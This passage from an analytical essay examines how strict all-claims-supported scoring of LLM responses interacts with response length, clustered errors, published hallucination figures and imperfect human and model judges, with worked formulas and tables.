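For example, an article says that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on Mount Everest, and "That's why" an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and collect it. One summary drops the sentences about trash, so "That's why" follows a sentence saying that most climbers fail to reach the top.

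The 30.3% figure overstates how often readers would form a false belief. The two most common faults, unclear references and incomplete connections, mainly confuse readers. The other three faults affect at most 10% of the summaries.

Rashkin and colleagues found far fewer problems with one such system. Of the summaries annotators could interpret, 99.4% were attributable. But this excluded the 10% they could not interpret, which probably included many with unclear pronouns. Their annotators also answered one general question about support, while Zhang and colleagues asked about each fault separately. A general instruction to read the whole text may not make people notice how its sentences combine.

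*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often errors arise when a model joins true claims. It split biographies into claims, kept the true ones, and had a small language model merge them into prose. The merged text was 94.4% factual for one set of biographies and 92.7% for another. The researchers examined 20 outputs with errors and found errors introduced by the merging in only 5.

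### Supported responses that fail piece by piece

Checking pieces separately can also make a good response fail. As earlier sections described, a claim can fail because "it" no longer refers to anything, and a source passage can lose its context in the same way when it is separated from the full document. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a response says that Ann Veneman received an award from a university. The retrieved passage describes the award but calls the recipient only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators rejected the response, although the full document might have made clear who she was.

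Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem with AlignScore and another checker that compares single sentences with the source. Both gave low scores to correct summaries as well as altered ones, probably because sentences are ambiguous without the surrounding sentences.

Other claims need more than one passage to support them. If one page says that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 and another says that it closed in 1978, the two pages together support the claim that it closed 46 years after opening, but neither does alone. Rashkin and colleagues use the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To check it, a person has to add the lengths of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and know that these films make up the trilogy. The automatic score for RARR, which uses the best single snippet, could be low for such a claim when the lengths are in different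 snippets.

*Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by defining the evidence for a sentence as the smallest set of source sentences that contains everything needed to judge that sentence, including whatever identifies the people it mentions.

Combining passages can also mislead a checker. Together, the pages about the two Dick Hanleys seem to support the merged biography, so a checker should confirm that passages are about the same person or thing before combining them.

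### Whether implied content counts as a claim

Much of this disagreement is about whether a response's implications count as claims. If the response about Lindqvist implies that her design was faulty, an evaluator could add "the design caused the repairs" to the list of claims, and the response would fail. An evaluator who counts only what the response states would pass it.

In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue for counting implied content. They discuss the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers will assume that the fight came first, and many that it led to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are true, but the reader comes away with a false belief.

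A valid deduction can still mislead readers. If a source says that tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows that tariffs will rise for "either France or some other European countries". A reader would infer that other countries might be affected, but the source gives no reason to believe this. Chan and colleagues also warn that automated systems could learn to write claims that pass logical checks but still mislead people.

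The main argument for judging only what a text states is that people disagree about what it implies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, at least one of two annotators called 149 summaries misleading in a way not covered by the four more specific faults. Both called only 79 of them misleading in this way, even after seeing each other's answers and reconsidering the disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about connections without a linking word such as "but" or "because", partly because they expected too much ambiguity.

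It is also hard to know when to stop adding implied claims. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated parts, points out that anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion". A checker can therefore connect almost any two statements to almost any conclusion. This matters most under the strict rule, where one unsupported implied claim can make a response fail.

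The AIS framework does not settle the question. Its formal definition restates a sentence in a way that preserves its truth conditions, which would leave out most of what the sentence only hints at. But annotators are instructed to reject misleading wording and to ask whether the writer of the source would consider the output an accurate representation.

A reasonable compromise is to count an implication only if most readers would draw it from the text. This would include the identity of the person in a biography and the order of events in a story, but probably not the suspicion about Lindqvist's design. An evaluator can report doubtful cases separately. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of fact-checking requests on social media, asked a model for two verdicts on each post. One covered only the central claim and ignored missing context, while the other could be "mixed" if the claim was correct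 but misleadingly framed.

### A second check on the whole response

The practical remedy is to check the claims and then read the whole response against the source. The second checker should answer specific questions, such as whether the response merges different people, changes the order of events, adds a connection, or omits something that would change a reader's conclusion. With c = 1 if the response passes this check and c = 0 if it fails, the strict label becomes

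y = c × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Only responses whose claims have all passed need this check, because the others fail anyway. To avoid rejecting good responses, the evaluator should also recheck each failed claim with the full response and all the relevant passages in view.

Chan and colleagues propose a more systematic version called claim expansion. A language model lists the inferences readers are likely to draw from a claim, and the system checks each one. The claim's score is the share of inferences the system can verify, so a claim with four of five inferences verified scores 0.8. They have not tested the idea and acknowledge that the model may invent inferences or reproduce social biases. The method seems better suited to flagging responses for human review than to failing them automatically.

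Automatic checks still miss many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues built a program to find pronouns and phrases that refer to the wrong thing. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases it flagged, but missed more than half of the errors people had found. *RCMN* (2026), a test of how well models understand misleading messages, found that models given only a claim and its context could often predict how readers would interpret it. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when the cause was an omission.

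Human checks are slow. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' study, annotators took an average of 264 seconds to judge a summary and 73 seconds to judge an answer in a conversation. With five annotators, each summary took about 22 minutes of work. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the news articles, which annotators would also have to read to judge sentences separately.

Ernst and colleagues showed annotators the relevant source sentences, which cut the time for manual checks of long documents by 30%. This should help most with claims and connections that the response states. It is less safe for omissions, because a tool that selects evidence for "The Harrow Bridge closed in 1978" may not show the annotator that the bridge reopened in 1980.

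## How response length and clustered errors affect the strict score

A long response has more chances to fail the strict rule than a short one. Suppose that every claim has the same probability e of being unsupported, and that an error in one claim makes an error in another no more or less likely. The first claim is supported with probability 1 − e, and the first two are both supported with probability (1 − e)². A response with n claims therefore passes with probability

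(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Claim error rate | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

Two models that both have a 2% rate of unsupported claims can have strict scores of 82% and 13% if one writes 10 claims per response and the other writes 100. When the error rate e is small, the score depends almost entirely on n × e, the expected number of unsupported claims in a response with n claims. Halving the length therefore helps about as much as halving the error rate. A model that writes 30 claims per response with a 2% error rate passes 55% of the time. Reducing either the length to 15 claims or the error rate to 1% raises this to 74%.

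For 90% of responses to pass, the claim error rate has to be about 1% for responses of 10 claims, 0.35% for 30 claims and 0.1% for 100 claims. The strict score also becomes uninformative when nearly every response fails. For responses of 100 claims, reducing the error rate from 5% to 4% raises the strict score only from 0.6% to 1.7%.

Responses vary in length, and using the average length in the formula underestimates the pass rate. If half the responses have 5 claims and half have 55, the average is 30, and the formula gives a pass rate of 55% at an error rate of 2%. But the short responses pass 90% of the time and the long ones 33%, so the overall pass rate is 62%.

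### When errors come in clusters

The assumption that errors are independent matters more than the assumption about length. For example, 100 responses of 10 claims each might contain 50 unsupported claims in total, a claim error rate of 5%. If no response has more than one unsupported claim, 50 responses fail. If the errors fill whole responses, only 5 fail. If the errors are scattered at random, about 40 fail, because some responses get two or three by chance.

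For responses of equal length, the share that fails is at least e and at most n × e (or 100%, if that is less). These limits are useful when a company publishes only one of the two rates, but they are far apart for long responses.

Errors can cluster because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model's error rate per claim is 0.5% on four fifths of its questions and 8% on the rest, for an average of 2%. With 30 claims per response, 86% of its responses to the easier questions pass and 8% of its responses to the harder ones do, or 70% overall. If every question were equally hard, 55% would pass. One mistake can also cause others. If a response about the Harrow Bridge describes a different bridge, the designer, length and opening date will probably all be wrong.

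Where the errors fall within a response affects the pass rate much less. If ten claims each have a 5% chance of being unsupported, the response passes 59.9% of the time. If the first five are always right and the last five each have a 10% chance of being unsupported, it passes 59.0% of the time. Position does matter when shortening the response, because cutting the last five claims would raise the pass rate to 100% in the second case but only to 77% in the first.

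Some error detectors assume that mistakes carry forward. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for errors in long texts by passing a model's uncertainty about earlier words on to later ones. The paper's own detector scores each claim from its wording alone, so it cannot use earlier mistakes to predict later ones. These designs reflect what researchers expect but don't measure how often one error follows another, for which counts of errors per response are better evidence.

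### Error counts in answers to legal questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides such counts for eight systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches documents for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. The systems combine four language models with two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which uses a neural network to match meaning. The table covers 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each system's claim error rate and average number of claims.

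| System | Claims per answer | Claim error rate | Answers with an error | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 30% |
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 39% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 42% |
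| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% |

BM25 with GPT-4 has a lower claim error rate than E5 with Mixtral, but a larger share of its answers contain an error, mainly because they make more than twice as many claims. The effect of length is clearer between the two GPT-4 systems because they use the same language model on the same questions. Their claim error rates are almost equal, but 30.9% of answers from the system with longer answers contain an error, compared with 20.1% from the other.

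A system's claim error rate can rise while its share of answers with an error falls. Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 71 GDPR questions written by a legal expert. The claim error rate of BM25 with GPT-4 doubled from 2.9% to 5.8%, but the share of its answers with an error fell from 30.9% to 18.3%, because its average answer shrank from 13.5 claims to 3.8.

The claim error rate here is the average of the error rates of individual answers. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) counts a claim as an error only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. This is more lenient than requiring support from a retrieved passage. For BM25 with GPT-4, another 4.7% of claims were supported by the reference answer but not by any retrieved passage. Counting those as errors would raise the claim error rate to 7.6%,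 and at that rate the formula predicts that about two thirds of answers would fail.

Das and colleagues also report rates that count only contradicted claims, but these are hard to interpret. For BM25 with Mixtral, 20.8% of answers contain a contradicted claim, while 20.1% contain a claim that is either contradicted or unsupported. The second category includes the first, so its rate could not be lower if both rates used the same evidence. The contradicted claims may have come from a comparison with the reference answer alone.

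### How clustered the legal errors were

The formula overestimates the failure rate for seven of the eight systems, by 2 to 12 percentage points. This is partly because answers vary in length and partly because errors cluster in the same answers. Das and colleagues counted the answers with each number of errors, so we can compare the real answers with a random scattering of the same number of errors.

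| Number of errors in the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 + GPT-4, actual answers | 119 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E5 + GPT-4, errors scattered at random | 119 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E5 + GPT-5, actual answers | 95 | 32 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| E5 + GPT-5, errors scattered at random | 78 | 51 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The errors of E5 with GPT-4 look entirely random. Those of E5 with GPT-5 are clustered, with eight in one answer. Answers from E5 with GPT-5 also varied more in length, and longer answers would contain more errors even by chance. Adjusting roughly for length raises the expected number of error-free answers from 78 to about 84, still well below the actual 95.

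Clustering was much stronger for some systems on a second set of 168 French-language questions about Luxembourg's civil law. BM25 with Llama had a claim error rate of 17.9% and averaged 6.1 claims per answer. The formula predicts errors in 70% of answers, but only 45.8% had any. Much of the gap comes from differences between types of question. The claim error rate was 6.0% on questions written as if by a legal expert, 36.3% on those written as if by a civil officer, and 37.9% on those written as if by an ordinary citizen. Applying the formula to each group separately, and assuming the same number of claims per answer in all three, lowers the prediction from 70% to 55%.

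Poor retrieval may explain some of these clusters, since a model given the wrong passages has little to base any of its claims on. With Llama, BM25 found passages supporting 82.9% of the claims in the GDPR reference answers, but only 65.1% of those in the civil law answers.

A high share of bad answers with a low claim error rate indicates that errors are spread across many answers, as Das and colleagues say of BM25 with GPT-4. But with 13.5 claims per answer, independent errors would produce nearly the same result. The claim error rate also varies a lot between short answers even when errors are independent, because one error in six claims is 17%, so a large standard deviation is weaker evidence of concentrated errors than Das and colleagues suggest. For E5 with Mixtral, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, and the actual one was 10.1. For BM25 with Llama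 on civil law, independent errors would give 15.5 points and the actual figure was 25.8, which is much better evidence of clustering.

### OpenAI's claim and response figures

The chart published with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the average number of correct claims per response as well as the two error rates, so we can calculate the average total number of claims. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims at an error rate of 4.5% means about 7.5 claims per response.

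| Model | Incorrect claims | Total claims per response | Responses with any error, by the formula | Responses with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |

Gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% claim error rate and 4.8% response error rate don't show that its errors are concentrated in a few very bad responses, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the response rate leaves them out. If errors were independent, one major error in about 150 claims would be enough to produce the 4.8%, and roughly one in seven incorrect claims would be major. If errors were strongly clustered, a larger proportion of the incorrect claims could be major with the same response rate. Distinguishing the two cases would require the percentage of responses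 with any error, which the chart doesn't include.

The chart helps explain why o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o on claims but slightly worse on responses. If errors are independent, the reported rates imply that 2.8% of o3's claims contained a major error, compared with 2.9% of GPT-4o's. But o3 made about one more claim per response, and with differences this tiny, that is enough to reverse the order. If o3 had made 7.8 claims per response, as GPT-4o did, about 20% of its responses would have had a major error, just below GPT-4o's 20.6%.

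Improvements can also differ in size between the two levels. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's claim error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. If only the claim error rate had changed, the share of responses with any error would have fallen by less than 65%, because some responses that lost one error would still have another. The larger fall at the response level suggests that major errors declined faster than minor ones, though shorter responses and more clustering may also have contributed.

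The pattern was the opposite for GPT-5.4. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any errors. Independent errors could produce these figures if each response had 26 claims and the claim error rate fell from 6% to 4%. The share of responses with an error would then fall from 80% to 65%, which is 18% lower. Responses with 13 claims and a fall in the claim error rate from 12% to 8% would give about the same reductions, so readers can't work out the response length or the error rates from the published percentages.

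Longer answers are another possible cause. When errors are rare, the share of responses with an error is close to n × e, so the two percentages would fit if GPT-5.4 made about 22% more claims per response. OpenAI's system cards conflict on whether GPT-5.4's answers are longer than GPT-5.2's. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists an average of 3,311 characters for GPT-5.4 and 2,676 for GPT-5.2, while the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists 2,275 and 2,645. The first explanation seems more likely, because prompts that users have flagged are unusually difficult and many responses to them probably contain several errors.

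A newsletter by karozieminski reports an even wider gap for GPT-5.5, which improved by about 23% on claims but only 3% on responses, and attributes it to GPT-5.5 putting more facts into each answer. The size of the gap is consistent with that explanation. If GPT-5.4 made 26 claims per response with an error rate of 4%, and the 23% refers to a fall in that rate, the share of responses with an error should have fallen by about 15% at the same length. A fall of only 3% would require about 32 claims per response. The length data in the GPT-5.6 card give less clear support, since GPT-5.5's answers were 15% longer than GPT-5.4's on a test for clinicians but only 2% longer on HealthBench.

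### Changes in what OpenAI reports

OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.2 announcement that claim error rates are far lower than response error rates because most responses contain many claims. The GPT-5.2 system card shows both rates in charts. Aigazine, a news site, reports that 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses had a major error. Each failing response contains at least one incorrect claim, so the responses must have averaged at least seven claims.

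The same charts reportedly show GPT-5 Thinking with error rates of 1.1% for claims and 7.3% for responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the original GPT-5 card. The claim rate fell by about three quarters and the response rate rose by about half, although the model was nominally the same. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading model or the version of GPT-5. Splitting responses into smaller claims could also lower the claim rate, because it can add correct claims to the total without changing the response rate. These possible differences make it risky to compare rates from different system cards.

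For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes only response-level measures of hallucination, which are whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged error. It describes the same two measures for GPT-6 Astra. Neither card's section on hallucinations gives a claim error rate or the number of claims per response, so readers can't tell how much of an improvement comes from better accuracy and how much from changes in response length.

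On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, averaged 1,764 characters per answer, 24% fewer than GPT-5.5's 2,313. OpenAI says that Sol makes slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and shorter answers could account for this without any gain in accuracy per claim. OpenAI reports an average of 1,760 characters for Astra, so the larger improvement from Sol to Astra is harder to explain by length. This evidence is only indirect, because health conversations may not be typical of the prompts that users flagged.

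### The incentive to write less

A developer can raise a model's strict score by making the model more accurate or by having it make fewer claims. Making fewer claims sometimes improves a response. Suppose a response has nine claims that each have a 1% chance of being unsupported and one with a 20% chance. It passes 73% of the time. Leaving out the doubtful claim raises this to 91%, while leaving out one of the safer claims raises it only to 74%. A model that can identify its doubtful claims therefore gains most by omitting them, which also benefits readers.

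Dropping any claim slightly raises the expected strict score, even if the claim is almost certainly right and the reader needs it. In the GDPR results, E5 with Mixtral had fewer bad answers than BM25 with GPT-4, but it also gave fewer than half as many supported claims, about 5.7 per answer compared with 13.1. An eligibility filter, which rejects responses that ignore the request, would not remove this difference if the shorter answers still addressed the question.

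The strict score is not even a good guide to length for readers who follow the strict rule themselves. Suppose a reader discards every response that contains an unsupported claim and uses all the others. The average number of claims the reader can use is then

n × (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose a reader discards every response that contains an unsupported claim. If 2% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, the reader keeps an average of 8.2 claims per response when responses have 10 claims, 16.4 when they have 30, and 13.3 when they have 100. The average peaks at 18.2 when responses have about 50 claims, which is close to one divided by the error rate, though only 36% of responses pass at that length. A developer who maximised the strict score would choose much shorter responses and leave this reader with less information. The calculation assumes that someone has already found the failing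 responses and that every claim is equally useful, so it isn't a recommendation to write 50 claims.

### Comparing models at the same length

The most direct way to remove the effect of length is to ask every model for the same number of facts, such as ten about the Harrow Bridge. This works well for biographies and summaries but is artificial for questions with a short answer. An evaluator can instead compare only responses of similar length, though one model's long responses may answer harder questions than another's.

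It is also possible to convert a strict score into an error rate per claim. If a share s of responses passes and the responses have n claims, the rate that would produce this score under independence is

1 − s^(1/n).

For the GDPR questions, this gives 2.7% for BM25 with GPT-4 and 4.0% for E5 with Mixtral. With ten claims per answer, about 24% of the first system's answers and 33% of the second's would contain an error, so the order reverses again. The conversion allows for some clustering because it uses the observed failures, but it assumes that a model asked to write more would be as accurate on the extra claims as on the rest. That assumption is doubtful, since a model that writes six claims may have stopped there because it had nothing else reliable to add.

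OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length with a fixed penalty. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria on that test, so length biases scores upward, the opposite of its effect on the strict score. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers were much longer, so after the adjustment it scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

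A fixed adjustment would suit the strict score less well, because extra claims lower the pass rate by less when a response is already long. At an error rate of 2%, going from 10 claims to 20 lowers the pass rate by 15 percentage points, while going from 100 to 110 lowers it by about 2. Reporting the strict score separately for short, medium and long responses would be simpler and show readers the effect of length directly.

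### How many responses an evaluation needs

Each response contributes only a pass or a fail to the strict score, so the score is imprecise unless the test is large. With N responses and a strict score of s, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/N). For a score of 70%, this is 7.4 percentage points with 149 responses. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,000 responses, and 1 point requires about 8,000. If two models answered different questions, an evaluator would need about 1,250 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between strict scores of 70% and 75%.

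A claim error rate seems to need fewer responses, since 149 responses with 13.5 claims each provide about 2,000 claims. But claims in the same response are not independent observations. If ρ is the correlation between errors in two claims from the same response, the claims are worth about as much as

(N × n) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the earlier example with five responses that were entirely wrong, ρ is 1, and the 1,000 claims are worth only 100. An evaluator who treated them as independent would report a margin of about 1.4 percentage points around the 5% error rate, when the true margin is about 4.3.

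In the legal results, clustering hardly matters for BM25 with GPT-4 on the GDPR. Treating every claim as independent gives a standard error of 0.37 points, and estimating it from the variation between answers gives 0.41. The effect is larger for BM25 with Llama on civil law, where the two figures are 1.2 and 2.0, so its roughly 1,025 claims carry about as much information as 370 independent ones.

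The usual remedy is to resample the data many times and measure how much the result varies. The evaluator has to draw whole responses, with all their claims, because resampling individual claims makes the margin of error too narrow. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in its capability tests, where it resampled a model's repeated attempts at each problem. This captures the randomness in the attempts but not all of the variation between problems.

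By these standards, the reversal between BM25 with GPT-4 and E5 with Mixtral is suggestive but not certain. The shares of answers with an error differ by 9.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.9 points if the two systems' results are treated as independent. The claim error rates differ by 1.8 points, with a margin of 1.8. Both systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give narrower margins, especially if they tended to fail on the same ones.

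Results for small groups of questions are much less reliable. BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the eight GDPR questions that contained a false assumption, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. When Das and colleagues tested the same system on 26 expert-written questions of this kind, 8 of the answers (31%) contained an error.

A published rate can also change for reasons other than sampling error. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours, and later changed it back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, setup and run, a variation as large as the hallucination rate itself.

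Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 300 items, the margin around 4.2% would be about 2.3 points, enough to include 2%, but with 3,000 items it would be 0.7 points. However, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and then returned to exactly 12.2%, so a temporary change in the setup or grading seems more likely than chance.

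## How mistakes by human and automated checkers affect the strict label

Checkers' mistakes, like a model's, accumulate as responses get longer. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. A fully supported response of 20 claims then has only a 54% chance of passing (0.97²⁰). The same mistakes lower the average share of claims marked as supported only from 100% to 97%.

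Suppose the checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and misses 20% of unsupported ones. A response with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim passes only if the checker misses the unsupported claim and accepts all the others, which happens 0.2 × 0.97¹⁹ = 11% of the time. The checker rejects the response the other 89% of the time, but it flags the unsupported claim only 80% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases, it rejects the response only because it wrongly flags supported claims. In another 35%, it flags the unsupported claim along with at least one supported claim. The label is usually right, but a developer who repaired every flagged claim would often rewrite correct text.

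| Claims in the response | Fully supported response passes | Response with one unsupported claim passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.9% | 17.7% | 68.2 points |
| 10 | 73.7% | 15.2% | 58.5 points |
| 20 | 54.4% | 11.2% | 43.2 points |
| 50 | 21.8% | 4.5% | 17.3 points |

The difference in the last column, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well the label separates fully supported responses from those with an unsupported claim. It is 100 points for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often. With 50 claims, this checker fails nearly every response, so a failing label is little evidence of an unsupported claim. A checker that passes 95% of fully supported 20-claim responses can wrongly reject only about one supported claim in 390.

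These figures are somewhat pessimistic because checkers' mistakes probably cluster, as models' errors do. A checker that misreads a long table in the source may mislabel several claims about it.

### Seven prompts for the same judges

Jacovi and colleagues tested how the wording of a judge's instructions affects both kinds of mistake. Before choosing judges for FACTS Grounding, which fails a response for a single ungrounded claim, they tried seven prompts on 402 responses that people had labelled. Each cell of the table gives the share of ungrounded responses that the judge accepted, then the share of grounded responses that it rejected.

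| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Template named after SimpleQA, a test of short answers | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| Label every sentence in one answer, then give a verdict | 45% / 11% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| A separate question about each span | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
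| One of four labels for each sentence | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| The same, with instructions to be very strict | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5% | 32% / 17% |
| The strict version, with a second check of each label | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

Judges that gave one verdict on the whole response accepted most ungrounded responses, probably because a response with one error looks mostly right. Asking about each span separately cut Claude's false acceptances from 73% to 21%, but Claude then rejected 22% of the grounded responses. Small error rates on individual spans could add up to this, since wrongly rejecting 2.5% of good spans would be enough if each response had ten spans. GPT-4o did best with the strict sentence labels, accepting 32% of ungrounded responses and rejecting 17% of grounded ones.

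Accuracy is a poor measure of these judges because about 85% of the responses were grounded. With one verdict per response, GPT-4o was right 84.7% of the time, the same as a judge that accepted every response. (The percentages fit 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded responses, four more than the stated total.) Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose prompts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses. They selected the third prompt in the table for Claude and the strict sentence labels for the other two. With these prompts, the judges behind the original leaderboard accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded responses in the test. Because there were only 62 such responses, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

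### Judges from 2025 and 2026

For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues tested newer judges on 320 labelled responses. The published precision and recall imply that 252 responses were grounded and 68 were not.

| Judge | Accepts ungrounded responses | Rejects grounded responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt (chosen) | 32% | 27% |
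| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original prompt | 66% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised prompt | 54% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt (chosen) | 51% | 17% |

Slightly revising the prompt changed GPT-5 from a lenient judge to a strict one. The newer judges made about as many mistakes as the older ones, although the two test sets may differ in difficulty.

These rates put a ceiling on leaderboard scores. The two chosen judges accept 83% and 73% of grounded responses, so a model that never made an ungrounded claim would score about 78%. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 89% for the original judges. The best score fell from 83.6% to 74.2% between the two versions, and the lower ceiling could explain most or all of that fall. A score of 74.2% is only about 4 points below the new ceiling.

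More recent judges still disagree about how many claims are unsupported. *EJAI* (2026), a study of a system for discussing the environmental effects of data centers, compared the labels of two judge models with those that four researchers, working in pairs, gave to 185 claims.

| Who labelled the claims | Claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with human labels | 20-claim responses that would pass |
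|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% | 46% |
| Human raters | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% | 5% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the flags fall at random. Under that assumption, a gap of about 10 points between the two models' claim rates would become a gap of 41 points in the strict score. When unsupported claims are rare, raw agreement tends to be higher for lenient judges. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with 90.5% of the human labels, so GPT-4o's better agreement figures are weak evidence that it is the better judge. *EJAI* sensibly reports the results from both judges.

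Matching averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, people and GPT-5.4 rated how well answers kept to the retrieved text on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were nearly identical, at 1.63 for people and 1.67 for the model, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.40). Such a judge could estimate an average well and still mislabel many responses.

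*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) is a small study of questions that the supplied documents only partly answer. It used RAGAS, a standard tool that calculates the supported share of a response, and counted any score below 1 as a failure. All 20 responses failed, including five that the study's author had judged clean. The author explains that RAGAS measures something slightly different, whether a response stays within its context, so not all five failures are necessarily mistakes. The study also replaced its own judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The new judge found many more added claims, and the comparison between the two models under test depended on which judge was used.

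Checkers still often miss errors when they have no fixed source. In tests of their checker EAVer, Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, without web search, accepted 69% of unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in another. The lowest rates for any system were 38% and 36%. Checking a claim against a supplied document should be easier, so the rates for attribution are probably lower.

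### Correcting a measured strict score

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake on whole responses, it is possible to estimate the true strict score from the measured one. Let θ be the true score, p the measured score, r the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad responses that it accepts. The judge passes some good responses and some bad ones, so on average

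p = θ × r + (1 − θ) × f.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses of 20 claims each, of which 700 are fully supported and 300 have one unsupported claim. The checker from the start of this section passes about 381 of the fully supported responses (r = 54.4%) and about 34 of the others (f = 11.2%), so the measured score is about 41.4%. The formula gives (41.4 − 11.2) / (54.4 − 11.2), or about 70%, which is the true score.

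Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. They point out that an uncorrected score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true score is f / (f + 1 − r). In their example, a judge that accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones gives the correct score on average only for a model whose true score is 75%. For the 20-claim checker, the mistakes cancel at 20%, so almost every model scores too low. For GPT-4o giving one verdict per response, they cancel at 99%, so almost every model scores too high.

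Judges' mistakes also shrink the differences between models, because the difference in measured scores equals the difference in true scores multiplied by r − f. With GPT-4o as the judge on the public half of the original FACTS Grounding test, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82.0% and o1-preview scored 50.1%. Applying the correction with GPT-4o's rates from the judge test changes these scores to about 98% and 35%.

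The corrected figures are much less certain. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

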